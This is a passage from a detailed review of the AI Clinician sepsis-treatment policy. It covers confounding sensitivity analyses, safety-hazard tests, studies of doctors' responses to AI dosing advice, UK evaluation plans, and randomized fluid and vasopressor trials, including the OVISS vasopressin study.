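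The limit on the odds also limits how far each patient's weight can be wrong. If π is the share of patients in the state who got the treatment, the correction to a treated patient's weight must lie between

π + (1 − π)/Γ and π + Γ(1 − π)

and the corrections must average 1 across the treated patients. With π = 0.3 and Γ = 2, the range is 0.65 to 1.7. In the worst case, every treated patient who died should have counted 1.7 times, which raises the mortality under the drug from 20% to 34%. In the best case they should have counted 0.65 times, which lowers it to 13%. The same calculation for the untreated patients, with π = 0.7, gives the last column.

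| Γ | Mortality if everyone got the drug | Mortality if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 26% |
| 1.3 | 16.8–24.2% | 24.2–28.3% |
| 2 | 13.0–34.0% | 22.1–33.8% |

Up to Γ = 1.3, the drug cannot be worse than no drug. Above that, the ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the data which is better.

The data cannot determine Γ, so someone with medical knowledge has to choose it. Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe the usual method of comparing the unrecorded factor with a recorded one. For example, if smoking changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5, and nobody can think of a hidden factor with twice the influence of smoking, a researcher might choose Γ = 3.

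### Why the range widens over many decisions

A patient in the AI Clinician's data could have up to 18 treatment decisions, and small distortions at each decision multiply. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified example. Half of all patients have a good outcome and half a bad one, whatever their treatment. At each step, doctors are slightly more likely to treat the patients with the good outlook. An evaluation of the policy "always treat" can use only the patients who were treated at every step, and as the number of steps grows, a growing share of them are patients who were going to do well anyway.

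The table applies their formula, with survival as the outcome and a true survival rate of 50% in every row. Their Γ limits how much the odds of treatment can differ between two patients with different hidden outlooks, whereas Bruns-Smith and Zhou limit how much one patient's odds can differ from the average for the state. If each patient's odds can differ from that average by a factor of up to 2, two patients' odds can differ from each other by a factor of up to 4.

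| Number of decisions | Apparent survival, Γ = 1.3 | Apparent survival, Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 58.6% |
| 5 | 65.8% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 78.8% | 97.0% |
| 18 | 91.4% | 99.8% |

With Γ = 1.3, doctors treat 53.3% of the patients who will live and 46.7% of those who will die. Nobody on the ward would notice this difference, but after 18 decisions it makes a treatment that has no effect appear to save nine patients in ten.

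The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much hidden confounding it would take to explain the AI Clinician's advantage. Without discounting, the 2018 values correspond to a mortality of 21.6% for the doctors and 7.8% for the AI policy. Suppose the policy would not change anyone's outcome, and doctors chose the recommended treatment 43.5% of the time in patients who would live and 40% of the time in patients who would die. After 14 steps, a survivor would be 3.2 times as likely as a non-survivor to have matched the policy throughout. Mortality among the matching patients would then be 7.8%, so confounding alone would produce the whole gap.

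This calculation overstates the bias in one respect, because it assumes that the difference persists at every step among patients with the same recorded state. In practice, a patient's outlook should gradually show up in blood pressure, lactate and other measurements. The real bias could be much smaller, or could go the other way. Trusting the gap still requires believing that doctors' unrecorded knowledge shifted their choices by less than a few percentage points per step, or that the shifts cancelled out.

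Bruns-Smith and Zhou reach a milder result under different assumptions. In a simple mathematical model, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of decisions if disturbances to the patient's condition fade, and exponentially if they build up. The error grows only with the logarithm of Γ, so the number of decisions can matter more than the strength of the confounder. Their method assumes that the hidden factor arises afresh at each step and depends only on the current state. A doctor's passing impression might fit that assumption, but an undrained abscess or a limit on care does not, because it lasts for days.

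### Sensitivity studies of sepsis treatment

Namkoong and colleagues tested their method on a sepsis simulator rather than patients' records. The simulator tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, glucose and whether the patient has diabetes, and offers antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation over at most five steps. The policies they compared differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the first step. They made the simulated doctors give antibiotics more often to patients whose hidden outlook was better, which led standard evaluation to exaggerate the benefit of antibiotics.

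They then assumed that hidden factors affected only this first decision. With a true Γ of 5, their bounds still showed that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplies or divides each patient's contribution by Γ, could no longer show this at 1.75. Evidence from records can therefore still support a conclusion under strong confounding if the effect is large and only one decision is affected.

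That condition hardly fits the AI Clinician. Namkoong and colleagues justify it by assuming that after the first antibiotics, a trained team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. But doctors keep adjusting doses of fluids and vasopressors at the bedside, and their practice varies widely.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou's study came closest to the AI Clinician. They used real MIMIC-III records, the 2018 paper's definition of the patient group and the same 25 treatments, but learned their own policy with a method based on decision trees. The reward was −1 for death and +1 for leaving hospital. Under the usual assumption of no hidden confounding, the policy's value was strongly positive for most patients. At Γ = 2, its worst-case average value was slightly negative. They conclude that a "modestly strong" hidden factor would be enough for the policy to do more harm than good.

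They also trained a policy to do as well as possible in the worst case. At Γ = 2, its average value stayed above zero. It left more patients untreated than the ordinary policy did, but it also gave more patients both a vasopressor and fluid. The number who would receive both rose more than tenfold between Γ = 1 and Γ = 2.5. So the recommended treatment depends on how much hidden confounding one assumes, and the true amount cannot be determined from the records. By Γ = 3, even this policy's worst-case values were mostly negative.

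These bounds are probably too pessimistic. Many patients' values fell below −1, which is the score for a death and the lowest the reward scheme allows. With more than two treatments, the method can also combine worst cases that could not all be true together. The bounds describe the worst case rather than the expected one, so the study does not show that the policy would harm anyone. Nobody appears to have calculated such bounds for the original AI policy.

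Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, used a simulator and real records. They trained several models that all fit the same data but explain it through different hidden factors, instead of fixing Γ. The learning method penalizes treatments whose estimated value differs between the models, so the policy avoids treatments whose apparent benefit could be due to confounding.

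An adapted version of the sepsis simulator gave the doctors each patient's diabetes status but left it out of the algorithm's data. More data reduced ordinary statistical uncertainty but not the disagreement about hidden factors. This disagreement was greatest for vasopressors, the only treatment that diabetes confounded in this simulator. The penalized policy earned higher returns than standard methods, especially when confounding was strong.

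Pace and colleagues tested their method on real data from more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, not all of them for sepsis. They withheld some recorded variables from the algorithm, then used those variables to evaluate the resulting policies for fluids and vasopressors. With 14 variables withheld, their method scored 62.2, against 59.3 for a standard offline method. With none withheld, the scores were 67.6 and 68.2, a difference within the margin of error. The evaluation assumes that the full records contain every confounder, so it shows only that the method helps when the variables they withheld are missing.

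Their measurements of those variables help show how strongly an unrecorded factor could plausibly affect treatment. Among patients in the same state, the probability of a treatment could be up to 48 times as high depending on age, 8 times depending on weight and 2.8 times depending on whether the patient had sepsis. These are maximum ratios of probabilities, not odds, and a few unusual states may account for the largest. Even so, Γ = 2 does not seem an extreme assumption for a factor that doctors care about.

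### A stroke study from 2026

Rhee's August 2026 study of clot-preventing drugs shows how an apparent gain in real records can fade after adjustment. The confounder was stroke severity, which the registry recorded, so the study does not directly test hidden factors. Rhee's concern is that the reward depended mainly on disability three months after the stroke, which reflects how ill patients were on arrival as well as how well their treatment worked.

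Each patient had one treatment decision in the acute phase and one at discharge. Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation because importance sampling had an effective sample size of only 93.6 out of 44,894 patients. With a reward that also penalized early deterioration, the learned policy scored 0.0101 higher than the doctors' decisions (p = 0.0002). The gain appeared statistically reliable, but even before adjustment it was tiny, equal to about 0.06 points on the seven-grade disability scale.

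Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from 743 features that did not include treatment, and rewarded the policy only for outcomes better than predicted. He adjusted the penalty for early deterioration in the same way. The gain fell to 0.0025, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.007 (p = 0.291). This was about a quarter of the apparent gain, and it could be due to chance. In 35,744 patients with one-year outcomes, the same adjustments turned a gain of 0.0133 into a loss of 0.0004.

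In theory, subtracting a prediction made before treatment should not change the difference between two policies, because both start with the same patients. The drop therefore suggests that the fitted model had not properly adjusted for severity, even though severity was among its inputs. Part of the drop may have other causes, because Rhee trained a new policy for each reward and the adjusted reward no longer included a separate penalty for death. Adjusting only the final outcome turned the gain into a loss of 0.0065, so the result depends heavily on the form of adjustment. The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate.

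The unadjusted gain had an E-value of 18.37. The E-value, a common sensitivity check, estimates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result, so a high value usually suggests a robust result. Rhee calculated this one from the gain divided by its standard error, which gives even a tiny gain a high E-value if the estimate is precise. He acknowledges that this conversion is non-standard, and argues that E-values in any case miss confounding that enters through the reward. His review of the 2018 AI Clinician paper found no E-value and no adjustment of the reward for severity.

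Rhee is the study's only author and works for JLK, a medical AI company. His result weakens the commercial case for such systems, but other researchers have not yet repeated it in another registry.

### Using the records to choose trials

None of these researchers concludes that hospital records are useless. An estimate from those records has to be right to justify treating patients, but it can justify a trial if it identifies a promising question on which doctors are still undecided, because random assignment will then balance the unrecorded factors.

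Rhee found no reliable overall gain, but he estimated that the effect of treatment was 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones, and he proposes trials that study these groups separately. Data used only to suggest hypotheses still need adjustment. Hospitals whose doctors disagreed more with the policy seemed to have more to gain from it until he adjusted the reward. The severity pattern is also uncertain, because he found no comparable gradient when he looked at recurrent strokes instead of disability.

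Bruns-Smith and Zhou also feed their bounds into an algorithm that learns by experiment. The algorithm need not try a treatment on patients if even the best case for that treatment is worse than another option. In early simulations, the algorithm learned faster with the bounds than with no earlier data, but much more slowly when it used the earlier data without allowing for confounding. For sepsis, bounds as wide as those from MIMIC-III would probably rule out few doses. They could still help researchers choose a narrower question for a trial, such as whether to start a low dose of vasopressor before giving more fluid, instead of testing 750 recommendations at once.

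## Safety tests of the policy and studies with doctors

Some dosing mistakes are obvious without any estimate of survival. If a patient's mean arterial pressure (MAP) has dropped to 50 mmHg and a program recommends neither fluid nor a vasopressor, the advice is probably wrong, however high the policy's estimated value. After the 2018 paper, the Imperial group tested the policy's behaviour directly by checking whether it made dangerous recommendations for patients in old records. They then studied how doctors respond to good and bad advice.

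In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues described the restriction on rare treatments as a safety feature, but it doesn't rule out dangerous decisions that doctors make often.

### Four hazardous scenarios

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied a safety-engineering method to the AI Clinician. Engineers using this method list the hazards a system could cause, turn them into limits on its behaviour, test the system against those limits and revise it. The team included three of the AI Clinician's developers and two safety researchers from the University of York.

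Nobody knows the right dose for an individual patient, so the researchers used expert opinion and earlier studies to define four decisions that looked clearly wrong. Two of these definitions use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Data points with this condition | Share in which doctors made the unsafe decision |
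|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| B | MAP above 95 mmHg | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C | MAP at most 55 and CVP at most 5 mmHg | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| D | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15 mmHg and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 37% |

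In the MIMIC-III training data, doctors made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, or 2.2%. The AI policy would have made one at 20,079 points, 6.6% fewer. It did better than the doctors in scenarios A, B and D, while the difference in C was not statistically significant. Low and high blood pressure have no agreed definition, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds and got the same pattern.

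The advantage is small, and the policy still often left very low blood pressure untreated. Festor and colleagues plot the policy's rate of unsafe decisions in each scenario without stating the numbers, but the totals set a minimum for scenario A. If the policy did no better than the doctors in B and D and gave no fluid to anyone in C, those three scenarios would account for 7,164 unsafe decisions, leaving 12,915 for A. The policy would then have recommended little or no treatment for at least 44% of the points with a MAP below 55 mmHg. This suggests that the policy often gave advice like that in Jeter and colleagues' example of an untreated patient, although doctors did the same even more often.

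However, the doctors' 54% is not an error rate, because some of the decisions counted as unsafe may have been right for the patient. Festor and colleagues trained a model to predict when doctors would make an unsafe decision. In scenario A, these decisions were associated with lower SOFA scores, lower lactate and no sedation, so doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The records probably also include some dying patients whose doctors had stopped raising the doses. In scenario B, a patient with a brain haemorrhage may need unusually high blood pressure. Making fewer "unsafe" decisions than the doctors is therefore only weak evidence of better judgement.

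The statistical tests also treat every data point as independent. A patient whose blood pressure stays at 50 mmHg for hours contributes several nearly identical points, so the p-values understate the uncertainty.

It is also unclear how closely the tested policy matches the published one. The 2018 cohort had 17,083 admissions with at most 18 four-hour steps each, or no more than about 307,000 data points. Festor and colleagues report 984,269, which would fit one-hour steps for roughly 80% of those admissions. They call their model the original AI Clinician, but they may have rebuilt it with shorter steps.

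### Retraining with a penalty

The researchers then changed the reward, which had depended only on survival at 90 days. They subtracted 30 points whenever a doctor in the training data had made one of the four unsafe decisions, and retrained the policy with Q-learning. They chose a penalty large enough to change the policy by trial and error.

The retrained policy made 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors and 6% fewer than the policy before retraining. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps to correct untreated low blood pressure. By the same calculation as before, it would still have recommended little or no treatment for at least 40% of the points where MAP was below 55 mmHg.

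The change may have been modest because a policy built on clusters gives the same advice for every patient in a state. Suppose that in one state, giving nothing has a value of 50 and a low dose of vasopressor has a value of 35. If every untreated patient there had a MAP below 55, a 30-point penalty would cut the value of giving nothing to 20, and the policy would switch to the vasopressor. If only a third did, the average penalty would be 10 points. Giving nothing would then have a value of 40, so the policy would still recommend it, even for the patients with very low pressure. A rule that checks each patient's blood pressure before showing any advice would avoid this problem.

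Festor and colleagues concluded that they had made the policy safer without substantially reducing its performance. Their evidence was an off-policy value of 90 for the retrained policy, compared with 99.5 before retraining and 0 for the doctors. These values are implausible as estimates of survival. A value of 0 means half the patients die, whereas 18.9% of the 2018 cohort died within 90 days. Even without discounting, a value of 99.5 means only one patient in 400 dies. The researchers note that the retrained policy's value includes the new penalties, so part of its decline is expected.

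### What a policy can pass without being good

A policy passes this test by avoiding four specific errors, which even a very crude policy could do. A program that gave every patient 30 mL of fluid per hour and norepinephrine at 0.04 µg/kg/min would make none of these errors, but it would put thousands of people on a vasopressor they did not need.

Critics had worried most about low or moderate doses for patients with normal blood pressure, but none of the scenarios covers these. For the woman recovering from bypass surgery, Ji and colleagues' reproduction of the policy recommended the equivalent of 212 mL of fluid per hour, below the limit in scenario D, and a vasopressor dose far below the limit in scenario B, so this advice would have passed the test.

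Festor and colleagues describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient. They list further hazards for a finished product, such as giving large volumes of fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. They didn't assess whether patients who received the "safe" treatments fared better, because that would have brought back the problems of off-policy evaluation. They tested the retrained policy on the same four hazards they had penalized, using the training data, so its improvement is little evidence of how it would handle errors they hadn't anticipated.

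### How advice changes prescriptions

Doctors would decide whether to follow the AI Clinician, so its safety also depends on how they use its advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor reviewed 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The patients in the main experiment came from a set of 24 MIMIC-III cases.

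Every doctor worked under four conditions, each with different patients. In the baseline condition, the doctor saw only the patient's data. In the peer condition, the screen also showed the range of doses that doctors in the database had given to patients in the same state. In the other two, it instead showed the AI Clinician's recommended doses, with an explanation in only one of them. The researchers then compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient.

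| Information added | Average shift in fluid, mL/hour | Average shift in vasopressor, µg/kg/min |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

For the woman with pneumonia, on norepinephrine at 0.15 µg/kg/min, a shift of 0.05 would be a third of her dose.

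These averages probably overstate the influence of the advice. They are absolute differences from the baseline group, so chance variation inflates them. If doctors' fluid doses for a patient had a standard deviation of 200 mL per hour, two groups of 20 doctors would differ by about 50 mL per hour on average even if the advice had no effect. The study also does not establish that AI advice is more persuasive than peer advice, though Nagendran and colleagues interpret it that way. Each p-value compares one condition with the baseline, and the AI and peer conditions differed by only 20 mL per hour. The peer condition also showed doctors a range of doses, while the AI condition showed a single dose that was often different.

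Adding an explanation made no measurable difference, but the explanation gave no reason for the dose. It listed the five measurements in which the patient was closest to the centre of the assigned cluster, which may help a doctor understand why the program put the patient in a certain state. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than other doctors did.

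In this experiment, doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the advice was lower than the usual dose but more varied when it was higher, presumably because some doctors followed the higher advice and others did not. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician could reduce the large variation in practice. However, the 2018 policy recommended more vasopressor than doctors usually gave, so it might increase variation for that drug.

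Nagendran and colleagues could not tell whether the AI improved any prescription, because these cases have no known correct dose. The doctors also saw each patient only once, on a screen, and could not watch how the patient responded. They gave low ratings for their likelihood of using such a system for sepsis. On a scale from 1 to 5, senior doctors averaged 2.16 and doctors in training 2.55.

Researchers in the United States have studied the same kind of advice in more detail. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 clinicians from one hospital system used an interface that let them step through a patient's stay and compare the AI Clinician's predicted values with what doctors had done. A later study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, found that clinicians resisted AI input on decisions they considered routine, such as whether to treat low blood pressure at all, but were more open to it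 on questions that left room for judgement, such as how much fluid to give. Seeing what their peers had done led many to reconsider their first choice, which is a reason not to dismiss peer advice based on Nagendran's result.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared clinicians who saw AI advice with unaided clinicians. It recorded whether they chose a treatment the AI had mentioned, a neighbouring one on the dose grid, or something else. This method can detect when advice moves a doctor partway towards a mentioned treatment, as well as when the doctor chooses it. Suchi Saria, one of the authors, wrote the 2018 commentary on the AI Clinician and holds equity in Bayesian Health and several other companies.

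### Safe and unsafe advice in a simulated ward

The Imperial group built a more realistic test to find out whether doctors would catch dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated intensive-care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a team member playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients, choosing doses for each before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme under- or overdosing.

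The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, so the study tests the doctors rather than the AI Clinician. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, describes the system as a hypothetical AI and states the study would not specifically mention the AI Clinician.

Doctors were asked whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said yes in 83% of the 76 unsafe trials and 29% of the 152 safe ones, so about 13 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. The abstract reports a higher rejection rate of 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes requests for a senior opinion. The 29% it reports for safe recommendations does not. Doctors asked for a senior opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, so including those requests would raise the 29% to at least 36%.

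Stopping an unsafe dose did not mean that the doctor had ignored it. Unsafe advice shifted the doctors' own vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.01 for safe advice. (For fluids the shift was smaller after unsafe advice, 40 mL per hour against 80.) The researchers also calculated influence as a proportion:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

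An influence of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. With an influence of 0.2, a recommendation of 0.20 µg/kg/min would move the dose for the woman with pneumonia from 0.15 to 0.16, while a recommendation of 0.60 would move it to 0.24. A doctor could therefore reject the second recommendation as dangerous and still give her much more than originally planned.

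Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the doctor out of stopping the recommendation. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted the unsafe dose. That is too few to estimate how often this would happen on a real ward.

The 83% is probably too high for ordinary errors. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. A recommendation that is only moderately wrong, like the one for the bypass patient, would be harder to spot.

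The doctors also wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) reported that these doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) against 704 when it was safe. They did not look noticeably more at the four explanations shown beside it (an average of 94 fixations against 75), but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference.

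The team took this as a reason to doubt that explanations protect doctors from bad advice. The experiment did not test this fairly, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so doctors could not have used them to spot the error. An explanation tied to the actual dose might still help.

### Attempts to test the system in UK hospitals

In 2018 The Engineer reported that the team planned to trial the AI Clinician in UK hospitals. The first study, called XP1, received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. The protocol, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022), lists two public funders and describes the study as a "passive evaluation". The software would run in shadow mode, with its advice hidden from the doctors treating the patients.

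The registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2022), lists a target of 15 participants. Intensive-care doctors not treating the patient would say what doses they would give, before and after seeing the AI's doses, and rate the AI's doses on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The team would also record missing data, delays and crashes.

For the second study, XP2, the team planned to run the AI Clinician in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units, three at Imperial's hospitals and one at University College London Hospitals. The entry reproduced by Syfrah (2023) gives a target of 64 participants. Doctors would report whether the advice was appropriate, whether it would change their prescription and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose. Both studies exclude patients with limits on their care, such as those who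 are not to receive vasopressors.

It is unclear how far either study got. XP2's entry, submitted in January 2023, refers to XP1 as if the team had already tested the system's safety. But in October 2023, XP1's entry still listed Imperial as recruiting and University College London Hospitals as not yet recruiting, with completion planned for August 2024. The team planned to finish XP2 by June 2023, but its last posted status in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* is "Not yet enrolling". In November 2023, Nagendran and colleagues described the prospective evaluation as ongoing.

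Searches of the web and PubMed up to October 2026 found no published results from XP1 or XP2, so there is no public evidence of how the AI Clinician performs with live hospital data or how often doctors at the bedside agree with it. Even complete results would not show whether it saves lives, because XP2 would record deaths but has no comparison group treated without the system.

Faisal has since begun a related project for children. Rosetrees' *New AI-based system to help treat paediatric patients in intensive care* (2025) describes work by Imperial and the Children's Hospital of Orange County in California to train an "AI Clinician" model for paediatric intensive care. In Imperial College London's *AI partnership with California children's hospital set to transform patient care*, the hospital's chief scientific officer says the partners also want to predict critical events earlier. This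 is a new model for different patients, so its results will not show whether the 2018 policy is safe for adults with sepsis.

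## Clinical trials and later reinforcement-learning studies

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Several randomized trials have since compared similar strategies, although none used the AI Clinician. Random assignment avoids the confounding in estimates from old patient records.

### Trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues cited CENSER, a Thai trial of early norepinephrine. The investigators randomly assigned 310 patients with septic shock to a fixed norepinephrine dose of 0.05 µg/kg/min or a placebo, according to *Evidence for a personalized early start of norepinephrine in septic shock*. Doctors could add open-label norepinephrine in either group if blood pressure stayed low. According to *Fluids and Early Vasopressors in the Management of Septic Shock*, 76.1% of the early group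 had their shock under control after six hours, compared with 48.4% of the placebo group. The early group also had less fluid in the lungs and fewer new heart rhythm disturbances.

CENSER comes closest to testing one part of the AI Clinician's advice, because its dose was near 0.04 µg/kg/min, the median of the policy's lowest vasopressor level. The trial was too small to determine the effect on deaths. A later review, *Early Versus Delayed Norepinephrine Initiation in Septic Shock*, credits CENSER with reducing short-term mortality, but the difference was not statistically significant.

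Komorowski and colleagues had also cited the 2016 feasibility trial for CLASSIC, whose results "all pointed to benefit" from restricting fluid. The full CLASSIC trial followed in 2022, with 1,554 intensive-care patients in septic shock. Doctors gave one group fluid only for specific reasons, such as severely impaired circulation, and treated the other group as usual. The full trial did not confirm the benefit suggested by the feasibility trial.

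CLOVERS, published in 2023, tested both parts of the AI Clinician's average advice together. It enrolled 1,563 adults at 60 US centres, according to Medical Xpress (2023). These patients still had low blood pressure after one to three litres of fluid. For the next 24 hours, their doctors either limited fluid and favoured vasopressors or gave more fluid before turning to vasopressors, according to the abstract of *Early restrictive or liberal fluid management for sepsis*. The investigators stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to show a benefit.

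| Trial | Deaths counted | Less fluid or early vasopressor | Comparison group | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENSER | Within 28 days | 15.5% | 21.9% | −6.5 (about −15 to 2) |
| CLASSIC | Within 90 days | 42.3% | 42.1% | 0.1 (−4.7 to 4.9) |
| CLOVERS | Before discharge home, by day 90 | 14.0% | 14.9% | −0.9 (−4.4 to 2.6) |

Peake, Macdonald and colleagues published the newest trial, ARISE FLUIDS, in June 2026 as *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*. Its 963 patients, at 51 sites in three countries, had low blood pressure and raised lactate after at least a litre of fluid. In one group, doctors stopped giving resuscitation fluid and started a vasopressor at once, with 250 mL boluses allowed if needed. In the other group, doctors gave a further bolus of up to a litre within an hour and added a vasopressor later. This further bolus alone can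 exceed 946 mL, the most fluid the AI Clinician can recommend for four hours.

Over the first 24 hours, the vasopressor group received a median of 1.1 litres less fluid than the fluids group, and 86.5% of its patients received a vasopressor, compared with 67.6% in the fluids group. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital (difference 0.0, 95% interval −2.7 to 2.7). *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, a statement from the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, reports that survival at 90 days was also similar. Fluid in the lungs was less common in the vasopressor group (0.6% compared with 5.0%). Doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting, which may have influenced that diagnosis, but the difference is large and fits the concern about excess fluid that Komorowski and colleagues raised.

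Another trial, the UK's EVIS, whose protocol is NIHR's *Early Vasopressors in Sepsis* (2024), is not yet complete. Its original target was 3,286 patients, but DataLookout's *Early Vasopressors in Sepsis*, which tracks the registry entry, lists a target of 1,006 and main data collection ending in November 2026. The investigators also revised the primary outcome. If about 30% of patients die, a trial of 1,006 could reliably detect only a mortality difference of about 9 percentage points or more.

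Guidelines have moved towards giving vasopressors earlier to patients whose blood pressure stays low. The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline recommends norepinephrine within the first hour of resuscitation for these patients, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. This does not support the AI Clinician's more contested advice to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, and the trials did not test that advice.

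### What these trials can show about an individualized policy

The trials compared one general strategy with another, whereas the AI Clinician is supposed to choose the right dose for each patient. Two strategies can have the same average result even if the choice between them matters a great deal for individual patients, for example, if half do better with an early vasopressor and half with more fluid.

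| | Mortality with fluid first | Mortality with vasopressor first |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a vasopressor | 35.4% | 7.8% |
| Patients who need fluid | 7.8% | 35.4% |
| All patients | 21.6% | 21.6% |

A trial would find no difference between the strategies, even though a policy that always chose correctly between them would reduce mortality to 7.8% and one that always chose wrongly would raise it to 35.4%.

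The figures of 21.6% and 7.8% are the mortality rates implied by the AI Clinician's 2018 values without discounting. In this example, the wrong first choice would have to multiply a patient's risk of death by 4.5 to produce that gain. It is hard to believe that two treatments doctors routinely combine would have effects that large in opposite directions. The AI Clinician makes many choices over three days, so its gain could in principle come from smaller effects that add up. A gain of 2 percentage points would be much easier to believe, and none of the trials could rule it out.

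The trials weaken one simple explanation for the AI policy's high score, that doctors generally give too much fluid and too little vasopressor. Based on the CLOVERS confidence interval, correcting this in patients with low blood pressure would bring a benefit of at most 4.4 percentage points, about a third of the 2018 gap.

Researchers could also use the trial data to test the policy's advice for individual patients. They would run the policy on each patient's measurements at enrolment and check whether patients did better when randomly assigned to the strategy closer to its recommendation. Because assignment was random, confounding could not explain the result. However, this would test only the first treatment decision, and finding such differences between subgroups takes far more patients than finding an average effect.

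### The OVISS study

Reinforcement learning for sepsis reached a leading medical journal again in March 2025, when *JAMA* published the OVISS study. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when to give patients already receiving norepinephrine another drug that narrows blood vessels, the hormone vasopressin. Suchi Saria, who wrote a commentary on the AI Clinician in 2018, was a co-author. The model's only decision each hour is whether to start vasopressin, not what dose to give or when to stop.

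The team trained the model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, using up to 120 hours of data per patient. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere. Data on the outside patients came from the University of Pittsburgh's hospital system and two public databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU-CRD. Both databases are closely related to the AI Clinician's data, since MIMIC-IV covers the same Boston hospital and eICU-CRD comes from the Philips programme behind the eRI.

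In the outside hospitals, the model would have used vasopressin far more often than the doctors did, and in less severely ill patients.

| | Doctors | OVISS model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours since onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at start, µg/kg/min | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at start, mmol/L | 3.6 | 2.5 |

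The model's value, estimated by weighted importance sampling (WIS), was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). This difference can't be converted into lives saved. The study also reports a separate difference for each part of the reward. These range from 25 to 35, so the overall figure is evidently not their sum. Among the 628 California test patients, the interval ran from −48 to 129.

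In the second analysis, which is easier to interpret, the researchers recorded whether each hour's treatment matched the model's recommendation. They weighted patients to offset recorded differences that influenced treatment, and found that the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the recommendation (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the outside patients died, so 19% lower odds would mean a mortality of roughly 36%.

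Given earlier randomized trials, a benefit of that size is possible but uncertain. The two largest vasopressin trials, VASST and VANISH, found no survival benefit, according to *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a commentary from the European intensive-care society, ESICM. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, cite a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.04) for vasopressin and related drugs. The OVISS result converts to roughly 0.88, near the favourable end of that range. Murray and colleagues consider the benefit larger than expected and advise caution, but accept that timing and patient selection may matter.

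### How OVISS compares with the 2018 evidence

| Step | AI Clinician (2018) | OVISS (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | One of 25 dose combinations every four hours | Start vasopressin or wait, every hour |
| Reward | Survival at 90 days | Survival in hospital plus short-term improvements |
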